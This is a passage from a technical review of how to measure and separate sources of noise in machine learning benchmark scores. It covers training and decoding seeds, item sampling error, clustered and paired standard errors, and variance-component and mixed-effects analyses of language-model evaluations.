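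Haupt and colleagues attribute the rest to how the benchmarks were built. HellaSwag's designers chose wrong endings that language models score as plausible, so a slight change in the model can alter which ending it scores highest. On items that the model gets right, the right answer's median lead over the best wrong one is 0.003 log-probability per character on HellaSwag and 0.404 on MMLU. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because HellaSwag's endings are long and dividing by length makes their leads look smaller.

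Noise per item also does not determine noise in the benchmark score. In Madaan and colleagues' larger models, the order is reversed, and the score on MMLU, answered by letter, varies more than the score on HellaSwag (0.57 points against 0.21). The models and question formats differ between the studies, but both results could hold for the same model, because the variance of an average also depends on whether item scores rise and fall together. With 14,042 items, a correlation of 0.0001 between items makes the variance of the average more than double what it would be if the items were uncorrelated.

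Such a correlation in MMLU likely arises because a model that has not yet learned to answer by letter may pick one letter too often. If that letter depends on the seed, thousands of answers change together. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between the texts of the answers instead of their letters, the standard deviation on the same questions fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

### Are some seeds really better than others?

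Jordan argues that most variation in scores between ordinary training runs depends on which questions happen to be in the test set. A model that scores higher by luck would do no better than the others on new questions from the same source.

His main evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. He trained the same network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After full-length training, the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

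To estimate how much the models really differ, Jordan compares the observed variance with the variance that *independent errors* would produce. Errors are independent if knowing that a run got one image wrong says nothing about whether it got another wrong. Suppose that a fraction εᵢ of runs gets item i wrong. The variance of that item's score is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and for a test set of n items:

variance from independent errors = (ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)) / n²

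real variance between models ≈ observed variance − variance from independent errors

For full-length training on CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation across seeds was 0.149 points, and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.033 points. The result for ImageNet was similarly small.

Jordan reports several clear exceptions to the argument. After very short training on CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the real one was 0.52. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. The observed and real standard deviations were 0.80 and 0.21 points for the smaller model, but 2.24 and 2.08 for BERT-large, which Dodge and colleagues used. Real variance was also at least six times as large on three sets of images that differed in kind from the training images. Language-model benchmarks often differ from the training text too, so the CIFAR-10 result may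 not carry over to them.

Zhou and colleagues' data allow a further test. When there are only two possible answers, two runs disagree on item i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), which is twice the item's variance. If d is the average share of items on which two runs disagree, independent errors give:

seed standard deviation = √(d / 2n)

| Task | Items | Disagreement between runs | Expected from independent errors (points) | Reported (points) |
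|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| WiC | 638 | 20.9% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| COPA | 100 | 32.4% | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 277 | 28.2% | 2.3 | 18.2 |

Five seeds give only rough estimates, but the tasks clearly fall into two groups. On the first three, independent errors account for essentially all the variation, as Jordan would predict. On the last three, some models really are better than others, and retraining after a bad run would help.

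Jordan also gives a formula for estimating the variance from a single run. For two-answer tasks, the variance should be about the error rate divided by twice the number of test items. The formula fits 511 tasks built from CIFAR-10 very closely, but for BoolQ it gives a standard deviation of 0.48 points, twice the reported figure. The formula relies on two runs disagreeing on as many items as each gets wrong. Networks trained from scratch roughly meet this condition, but Zhou and colleagues' models each get 15% of BoolQ wrong and disagree on only 5%, probably because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

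Even where Jordan is right, the variation is harmless only for some purposes. Someone choosing a CIFAR-10 model to use can ignore it, and gains nothing by training many times and keeping the best. But it matters when comparing two methods with one run each. The difference between two equally good methods then has a standard deviation of 0.149 × √2, or 0.21 points, on that test set, so a lucky run can make one look better. Averaging over more seeds reduces this noise whether or not it reflects real differences between models. Disagreements between runs also matter to anyone affected by a single decision, such as a patient whose diagnosis would change with the seed.

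In the running example, method A has a seed standard deviation of 1 point on every task, but how much of that spread reflects real differences between A's models depends on the task. For a given accuracy p on n items, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). On task 1, with 8,000 items and 91% accuracy, the limit is 0.32 points, so at least 90% of the estimated variance reflects real differences. On task 4, with 200 items and 31% accuracy, the limit is 3.3 points, so the three models could be equally good.

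## Which uncertainty do repeated seeds leave out?

The spread between method A's three seeds on task 4 doesn't measure how much the score would change with 200 other items of the same kind, even if we add more seeds.

Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 questions right. Every rerun scores 50, so the seed standard deviation is zero. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool on which the model is right half the time, its score on a new sample of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this case to show that a second model with 52 correct answers is not reliably better, even if neither score would change on a rerun.

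The 5 points are the item sampling error. For a model that gives fixed answers and has accuracy p on n independent items, this error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is somewhat smaller for a model that varies between runs, so for method A the formula gives an upper limit of 0.32 points on task 1 and 3.3 points on task 4. The standard error from A's three seeds is 0.58 points on both tasks. This standard error therefore covers most of the uncertainty on task 1, which has 8,000 items, but very little on task 4.

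Real benchmarks often look more like task 4. For the language models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained with ten seeds, the formula gives about twice the seed standard deviation on five of the six scores in the previous section. The exception is MMLU answered by letter, where the formula gives 0.37 points and the seed standard deviation is 0.57.

Item sampling error doesn't matter when the goal is only to measure performance on those exact questions, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Most claims that one model is better at mathematics or programming are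 about generalized accuracy.

### Seed spread and item sampling error in VANTAGE-Bench

Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of uncertainty for the same model in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark that tests how well models understand footage from fixed cameras, such as those in warehouses and on roads. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times with different seeds and *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks the most probable next word. They also resampled the test items 10,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals. Dividing the half-width of each interval by 1.96 gives a standard error comparable to the seed standard deviation of a single run.

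| Task | Items | Seed standard deviation (points) | Standard error from resampling items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event verification | 163 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Video question answering | 1,195 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Spatial pointing | 1,005 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Video captioning | 104 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Object tracking | 200 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The standard error from resampling is between 3.6 and 15 times the seed standard deviation. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the seed figures show a score is reproducible but are "not a basis for judging whether two models differ". On event verification, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 82.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.1. The gap is 19 times Qwen's seed standard deviation, but it is smaller than the half-width of either Gemini's or GPT's confidence interval.

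The spread between runs can be larger than this with greedy decoding. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the software-repair problems in SWE-Bench-Verified. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with greedy decoding. An agent takes many steps, so a tiny numerical difference early on can probably change what it does later.

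### How Miller separates items from answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen larger population. Each item has an expected score, which is the share of attempts on which the model would get it right. An actual answer differs from this expected score by chance. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of a score on one randomly chosen item into two parts:

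total variance = variance of item difficulty + mean variance of answers to a given item

"Difficulty" here means the item's expected score for this model. Dividing both parts by n gives the variance of the benchmark score. Researchers who rerun a model on the same items can observe only the second part, the decoding noise.

For right-or-wrong answers, the two parts add up to p(1 − p). The same formula can therefore serve as an upper limit on both item sampling error and, as in the previous section, the seed noise that independent errors can produce.

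Giving the model K attempts at each item and averaging them divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. Miller works through a case in which expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of item difficulty is then 1/12 and the mean variance of answers is 1/6, so K answers multiply the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. For a benchmark of 100 items, this gives the following figures in points:

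| Answers per item | Decoding noise | Item sampling error | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A researcher who averages ten runs and reports only decoding noise would give ±1.3, although the standard error for new questions is 3.2. Beyond about ten answers per question, only adding more questions would reduce that standard error much. When a multiple-choice answer is a single token, researchers can remove decoding noise completely by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling repeated answers.

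Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, just to reduce noise. In the same example with true-or-false questions, greedy decoding turns every expected score above 0.5 into 1 and every score below it into 0. This removes the decoding noise but triples the variance of item difficulty from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per item stays the same, and averaging several answers per item can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. If expected scores range evenly from 1/3 to 1, greedy decoding raises the mean from 67% to 75%.

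### Decoding noise on small mathematics benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran trained models repeatedly on mathematics benchmarks with different decoding seeds. AIME 2024, taken from a US school competition, has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 points.

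Their text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but none in their main results table exceeds 9. The larger figures are probably ranges between the best and worst of 20 runs. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. Scores can still vary by several points between seeds when each one averages several answers per problem. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 on AIME 2024 with three evaluation seeds, although each score averaged eight answers per problem.

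Averaging over ten seeds reduces the DeepSeek model's decoding noise from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the total standard error falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points because repeated seeds don't reduce the error from sampling items. The law of total variance lets us separate the two sources. The total variance per item is 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205, of which decoding contributes 30 × 0.048² = 0.069. The remaining 0.136 comes from differences in item difficulty, which give a sampling error of √(0.136/30), or 6.7 points, over 30 items.

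This weakens one of Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusions. FastCuRL, a further-trained version of the same DeepSeek model, beat it by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 4.7 on AIME 2025. They interpret the smaller gain on AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting to the older problems. But the 2.9-point difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.9 points from decoding alone, and the two exams also contain different problems.

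### Clustered standard errors

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several questions about each passage, and a model that misinterprets a passage may get all of them wrong.

Suppose the 100 questions in the first example came from 25 passages with four questions each, and for each passage the model got all four right or all four wrong. The benchmark would then contain only 25 independent observations, and the item sampling error would be √(0.25/25), or 10 points instead of 5.

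Real groups usually fall between this extreme and full independence. A *clustered standard error* measures how strongly scores move together within groups and adjusts for it. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score, then:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group) / n²

Two scores from the same group add to the variance when both are above the mean or both are below it. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products of their deviations from the mean roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

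Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows how many independent items would produce a standard error as large as the clustered one.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
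| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

On DROP, ignoring the groups makes the confidence interval a third of its proper width. On RACE-H, which has about 3 questions per passage compared with DROP's 16, the clustered standard error is only about 10% larger than the ordinary one. Miller says the intervals for reading benchmarks in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow because they ignore the groups.

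The same problem arises when a model answers each question several times. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct 3.2. Similarly, in object tracking, a model that loses an object in one video frame will probably miss it in the next, so Bhat and colleagues resampled the 200 tracked objects instead of individual frames.

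### Comparing models on the same items

The item sampling error of one model's score often overstates the uncertainty of a comparison. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores. A *paired comparison* uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every item, then calculating the standard error of the differences:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

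The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models. Pairing removes the variance from this shared difficulty, but not the variance from decoding noise, which is independent across the two models.

Wang applied paired comparisons to all pairs of models on many benchmarks, but left pairs that clearly differed out of the plots. The full analysis covers more than 100,000 pairs and millions of answers. For MATH500, it includes about 1,000 answers per model and question, enough to precisely separate decoding noise (which Wang calls "prediction noise") from item sampling error ("data noise").

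On most benchmarks, accuracy alone predicted the total noise in a comparison. With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference between two models was close to the standard error of a single model, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of items.

Wang explains the pattern with two simplifying assumptions. The first is that expected scores follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across items, so a model gets most items either almost always right or almost always wrong. The second is that two models of similar ability have the same expected score on each item. Decoding noise then makes up exactly half of each model's variance, or p(1 − p)/2. The other half comes from differences in expected score between items, and pairing removes it. The variance of the paired difference is therefore the sum of the two models' decoding noise, p(1 − p).

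Wang also found that decoding noise usually exceeds item sampling error in paired comparisons. On MATH500, item sampling error was typically less than half as large as decoding noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-Bench-Verified, it was about a sixth as large. Averaging 36 answers per item would then cut the total to about a quarter of the original noise. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how pairing and averaging combine for models with about 50% accuracy:

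| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Each technique alone removes about half of the variance, as the Beta model predicts. With both, researchers can detect differences a third to a fifth as large.

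This result and Bhat and colleagues' claim that item sampling is the dominant source of uncertainty seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Bhat and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes most decoding noise, and calculated intervals for one model at a time, which keeps all the shared difficulty. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, decoding noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item sampling error was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

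Models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU are another exception, because their answers behave more like independent guesses than the Beta model predicts. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that score correctness, and the analysis does not correct for clustered items. The item sampling error on a benchmark such as DROP could therefore be much larger than this method would show.

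Wang's rule of thumb is useful for results reported with decoding seeds only. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a new way of generating answers on 600 school mathematics problems. The new method beat the standard one, which takes a vote among several answers, with all five decoding seeds and by an average of 2.06 points. At 79% accuracy on 600 items, the rule gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for a single comparison. Voting and averaging over seeds should reduce this, but by an unknown amount, so the five wins don't show whether the gain would hold on other problems. The paper cautions that its seed standard deviations "are not significance thresholds".

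Averaging also makes very small differences detectable. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough repetitions will show that the second is better. But a majority vote over many answers to each question would bring both models to 100% accuracy, so Wang recommends judging the size of a difference separately from its significance.

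### Decoding seeds and training seeds

Many papers use "seed" for both decoding seeds and training seeds, although only training seeds produce new models. *Trajectory as the Teacher* (2026) distinguishes the two, stating that its intervals from five decoding seeds cover variation from sampling at a fixed checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model) and exclude variance between independent training runs.

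The distinction also affects the calculation. With decoding seeds, the model draws its answer to each item separately, so chance errors on different items are independent. The spread of the whole score then follows from the results on individual items:

variance of the score across decoding seeds = mean variance of answers to a given item / n

This shortcut is far more precise than calculating a standard deviation from a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 items, the variance of the ordinary estimate was about 500 times that of the shortcut. The typical error in the estimated variance was therefore about 70% for the ordinary method and 3% for the shortcut.

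Wang warns that the shortcut fails for training seeds, because one training run can shift many items together. Kirouane and Petrocheilos observed an extreme case in one of their Greek models, where changing the training seed cut the share of true statements it recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other answer classes. The shortcut would treat those changed answers as independent changes that mostly cancel out. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the equivalent calculation in the previous section gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the observed standard deviation was 18.2.

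An error bar based on items, by contrast, describes one trained model and leaves out the variation between training runs. Wang used the usual item-based test to compare pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were less common than chance alone would produce on HellaSwag, and more common on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Such a difference can be real for the two models, but it isn't evidence about the training method, which was the same for both.

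*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) measured all three sources of uncertainty. Its method, CANON, has a model solve each problem 32 times, then trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a solution with the most common answer. Scores are averages over 32 answers per problem.

| What changes | AMC, 83 problems (points) | AIME 2024, 30 problems (points) |
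|---|---|---|
| Decoding seed, same trained model | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Training seed | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Problems, for CANON's gain over the original model | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The first two rows are standard deviations of a single score. The last is a standard error, calculated here from the width of the 95% intervals. For AMC, the interval for the 10.5-point gain runs from 5.8 to 15.6. The paper gives the training-seed figure for AMC as 0.3 because it divides by three for AMC, instead of by two as it does for AIME.

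The 1.7-point standard deviation on AIME includes decoding noise, since each newly trained model also generates new answers. Subtracting the decoding variance (1.7² − 1.2²) leaves a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for training itself, but four training runs and three decoding runs are too few for a reliable estimate. The item-based interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it resamples the problems while keeping the trained model fixed. In this experiment, CANON trained on the test problems without their answers, so a new set of problems would also produce a new model.

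Testing every training seed with every decoding seed separates training variation from decoding variation more directly. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) did this for graph-generating models, with two training seeds and five decoding seeds on each dataset. The difference between the two trained models' averages was always smaller than the standard deviation across decoding seeds. This is limited evidence that training is stable, because each average covers five runs, and decoding noise alone would therefore give the difference a standard error of only 0.63 of that standard deviation. Two training runs also leave only one degree of freedom for estimating how much training varies.

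## How can seed variance and task differences be estimated separately?

The study of graph-generating models tested every training seed with every decoding seed. This is a *crossed* design, because every level of one factor occurs with every level of the other. Researchers can cross seeds with tasks in the same way, then use an *analysis of variance* to divide the variation in scores among its sources. The estimated variance from each source is a *variance component*.

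### Which terms can an experiment separate?

The usual model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + task effect + seed effect + task-by-seed interaction + residual

The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than average. The seed effect is how far one trained model scores above or below the others, averaged over all tasks. The interaction covers cases where a model does unusually well or badly on one task. The residual is the variation between repeated scorings of the same model on the same task, mainly from decoding noise. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

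| Experiment | Variances it can estimate | Terms that stay mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate run for each task and seed, scored once | Tasks; runs within tasks | Seed, interaction and residual |
| One model per seed, scored once on every task | Tasks; seeds | Interaction and residual |
| One model per seed, scored several times on every task | All four | None |

If each seed produces one model that is evaluated on every task, a good model raises the scores on all tasks, so the seed effect can be estimated from each seed's average score across tasks. There is no common seed effect to estimate if each task has its own separate training runs.

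The seed effect's share of the variance within tasks is the correlation ρ from the earlier formula for the macro-average. With K tasks, that formula becomes:

variance of the macro-average across seeds = seed variance + (interaction variance + residual variance) / K

Adding tasks shrinks only the second part.

Holding a factor constant in an experiment also makes some variance terms impossible to separate. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a study of a single language model can't separate an item's general difficulty from its difficulty for that model. Method A has the same problem with tasks. All its scores come from one backbone, so the task effects include any task-by-backbone interaction.

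### An analysis of variance for method A

Method A has separate runs for each task, so the variation in its twelve scores can be split into two components. As before, task differences contribute 6,000 to the sum of squares and seeds contribute 8. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Standard deviation |
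|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 666.3 | 25.8 |
| Runs within tasks | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The within-task mean square, 1, estimates the seed variance directly. The between-task mean square, 2,000, also includes seed noise, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of it. Its expected value is the seed variance plus three times the task variance, so the estimated task variance is (2,000 − 1) / 3, or 666.3. Tasks therefore account for 666.3 / 667.3, or 99.9%, of the variance.

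The correction is negligible here but matters when scores differ little between tasks and vary a lot between seeds. The task component also includes item sampling error, since every run uses the same items. For method A, that error can account for at most 4 of the 666, even with only 200 items in task 4.

Suppose instead that the same table came from three models, each tested on all four tasks. The column averages of 60.75, 60.75 and 61.5 give a seed sum of squares of 1.5 with two degrees of freedom, so the seed mean square is 0.75. The remaining sum of squares, 6.5 with six degrees of freedom, gives a mean square of 1.08 for the interaction and residual. The estimated seed variance is therefore (0.75 − 1.08) / 4 = −0.08. A true variance cannot be negative, so we can reasonably read this estimate as no sign of a shared seed effect. In the sorted table, whose columns average 60, 61 and 62,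 the same calculation gives a seed variance of 1 and a mean square of 0 for the interaction and residual.

### Why 99.9% does not tell us whether A beats B

Subtracting 10 points from all of B's scores would make B clearly worse than A without changing either method's variance components. The 99.9% reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and those differences cancel when both methods are compared on the same tasks.

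B's lead over A is −2, 3, 5 and 5 points on the four tasks, with a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 10.9. Seed noise accounts for 0.67 of that variance, 0.33 from each method's three-run mean. Subtracting it leaves 10.25, a standard deviation of 3.2 points across tasks, which is the task-by-method interaction. Part of this variation could be item sampling error, particularly on task 4. Whether the rest belongs in the error bar depends on whether the conclusion should extend to new tasks.

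*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, with an alternative called recos on 77 combinations of 11 models and 7 datasets. The split is even more lopsided here, with models, datasets and their combinations accounting for more than 99.9% of the variance in scores. Recos scores only 0.29 points higher on average, but the standard error of that difference is 0.041, so it is easy to detect. Of the variance components, only the residual (0.064) enters the standard error, which is √(2 × 0.064 / 77) = 0.041. This calculation treats the 77 gains as independent, so the standard error will be too small if some models or datasets consistently benefit more than others.

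Interactions between benchmarks and models can also change leaderboard rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Its statistical model has a separate term for this interaction because it can reorder the models even when their average abilities stay the same, whereas a benchmark that is equally hard for all models can't.

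### Variance between and within languages

Sälevä and colleagues estimated the components in three multilingual studies, treating each language or dataset as a task. They split the variance of a score into three parts:

variance of a score = between-language variance + seed variance + test-set variance

To estimate the variation due to seeds, they measured the spread of scores across seeds on the original test set. To estimate the variation due to the choice of test items, they bootstrapped the items separately for each seed, calculated the spread of the resulting scores, and averaged those spreads over seeds.

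The first study tested four language models on XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions in 12 languages. Each model answered every question five times, so "seed" here means a decoding seed. The figures are standard deviations in F1 points, and the last three columns are averages over languages.

| Model | Between languages | Within a language, total | From seeds | From test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aya-expanse-8B | 12.01 | 1.47 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
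| TowerInstruct-7B | 11.03 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Clarus-7B | 8.92 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| gemma2-9B | 5.05 | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Squaring these figures gives a between-language share of roughly 95% for gemma2 and above 98% for the others. Aya-expanse's scores vary most between languages, yet it has the highest score in all 12.

The second study covered translation between English and eight other languages in both directions, again with five samples per sentence. The ratio of between-language to within-language standard deviation depended on the metric. For aya-expanse, it was 11 in BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, but only about 3 in COMET, which uses a trained model to rate translations. Some of the variation between languages in BLEU may therefore come from the metric.

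The translation scores also show that the difference between two models can vary much less than either model's scores. Aya-expanse and TowerInstruct have between-language standard deviations of 7.1 and 8.5 BLEU points, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 2.7 across the 16 directions, calculated from the published differences. It ranges from 7.2 points in TowerInstruct's favour, for English to Portuguese, to 2.5 in aya-expanse's favour, for Italian to English.

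The third study used real training seeds. It reanalysed 61 datasets for *named-entity recognition*, the task of finding names of people, places and organizations in text. The original researchers had fine-tuned three pretrained models with ten seeds each, both on each dataset separately (the "individual" condition) and on all the datasets together (the "concatenated" condition). Sälevä and colleagues added 100 bootstrap versions of each test set, which gave 1,000 scores per dataset for each model and condition.

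| Source | Individual | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Between datasets | 7.1–10.0 | 6.3–14.4 |
| Training seed | 1.2–1.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Test items | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.5 |

The ranges cover the three models. Training on all the data roughly halved the seed standard deviation for two of them and reduced it by about 30% for the third, probably because small datasets gained most from the extra examples. Test-item noise hardly changed, as expected when test sets stay the same size.

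### Drawing 10 datasets out of 61

Sälevä and colleagues then divided the difference between each pair of models by its standard error. They call the result an effect size and treat values above about 2 as significant. With all 61 datasets, 13 of the 15 comparisons had effect sizes above 2. When each simulated study used 10 datasets drawn at random from the 61, eight did. For Glot500, a model pretrained on about 500 languages, concatenated training scored 2.01 F1 points higher than individual training, and the effect size of this difference fell from 3.97 with all 61 datasets to 1.35 with 10.

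They attribute the fall to variation between languages, but the simulation also averages over fewer datasets. If noise is independent across datasets, averaging over 10 instead of 61 makes the seed and test-item error about 2.5 times as large (√6.1).

| Comparison of concatenated and individual training | Effect size, 61 datasets | Expected with 10 from noise alone | Effect size, 10 drawn at random |
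|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 3.97 | 1.6 | 1.35 |
| mBERT | 9.99 | 4.0 | 0.73 |

Having fewer datasets explains most of the fall for Glot500, but less than half of the increase in standard error for mBERT, an older multilingual model. The effect of concatenated training on mBERT must have varied widely between datasets, so the answer depends heavily on which ten datasets a researcher draws. The mBERT result is much better evidence for the warning about fixed benchmarks than the Glot500 result.

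Their resampling also draws each dataset's score independently. This is appropriate for individual training, but in the concatenated condition one seed produces one model for all 61 datasets, and a seed effect shared across datasets would make the true standard error larger than the estimate. Even if seed noise were perfectly correlated across datasets, Glot500's original effect size would be about 2.5.

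### Generalizability theory and the XLand-MiniGrid study

*Generalizability theory* applies variance components to the design of measurements. Researchers in education have long used it to separate differences between students from differences between examiners or questions. They first estimate the variance components, then use them in a *decision study*, or D study, to predict the error of other designs, such as one with more questions and fewer examiners.

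*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies it to agents trained in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only the area in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. The study trained one type of agent with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both. Every trained agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times with new random choices. Because the weights stayed fixed during these repeats, the design separates evaluation noise from the seed-by-map interaction.

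The estimates work upwards from the repeats, with each step subtracting the noise already accounted for:

evaluation noise = mean square of repeats

seed-by-map variance = (seed-by-map mean square − mean square of repeats) / 3

seed variance = (seed mean square − seed-by-map mean square) / (64 × 3)

map variance = (map mean square − seed-by-map mean square) / (30 × 3)

The table gives the results for the agent without memory, which succeeded in about 59% of episodes. An episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.

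| Source | Variance of one episode | Share | Contribution to variance between seeds' scores on 64 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% | 0, because all seeds play the same maps |
| Seed-by-map interaction | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 |

The seed accounts for the smallest share of the variance in a single episode's score. It accounts for the largest share, 58%, when seeds are compared by their overall scores, because averaging over 64 maps reduces the interaction and the noise but not the seed effect. A percentage of variance therefore means little unless the reader knows which score it refers to.

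For a claim about new maps, the variance must again include the map variance divided by 64. That term alone gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so without more maps, a 95% interval could not be narrower than about ±7.5 points, even with unlimited seeds.

The share of variance due to evaluation noise also depends on the metric. For the agent without memory, evaluation noise made up 37% of the variance between seeds in final success, but 75% of the variance in the area under the learning curve. For the agent with memory, Reveron-Fonseca recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task, and 76% of the variance in that verdict was evaluation noise. Replaying the saved agents with new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs.

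### Mixed-effects models

The formulas above assume a complete table with the same number of runs in every cell. *Mixed-effects models* estimate the same components from incomplete or uneven data, usually by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. They combine *fixed effects*, such as the two methods under comparison, with *random effects*, such as seeds or items treated as samples from a larger population. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search models, uses them instead of standard analysis of variance because its datasets contain different numbers of queries, and queries from the same dataset are not independent.

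Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, show how to test for a difference between two systems this way. They fit one model in which both systems have the same mean and another in which the means can differ. Both models include a random effect for each test item, which pairs the systems' scores on that item. If the second model makes the data much more probable than the first does, the difference is significant.

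They retrained the language model BART with 18 seeds to summarize news articles, and an altered version, BART+R3F, with five. The best run of BART+R3F scored 44.41 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, compared with 44.09 for the best run of BART. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the difference was only 0.1 standard deviations. This effect size is the difference divided by the spread of scores instead of the standard error, so it doesn't grow with more data, unlike the version Sälevä and colleagues use.

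That test covers variation between articles for two selected runs. Hagmann and colleagues recommend including many runs to support broader claims, but their basic model has a random effect only for items. If one run shifts thousands of items together, the model will treat each item as independent evidence about the method. Adding a random effect for the training run would correct this.

They also define a *reliability coefficient*, the share of variance that comes from differences between items rather than from training settings and other noise. They cite a convention that rates values above 90% as excellent. Method A's coefficient would be 99.9% if calculated for tasks instead of items, but this again does not indicate whether A is better than B.

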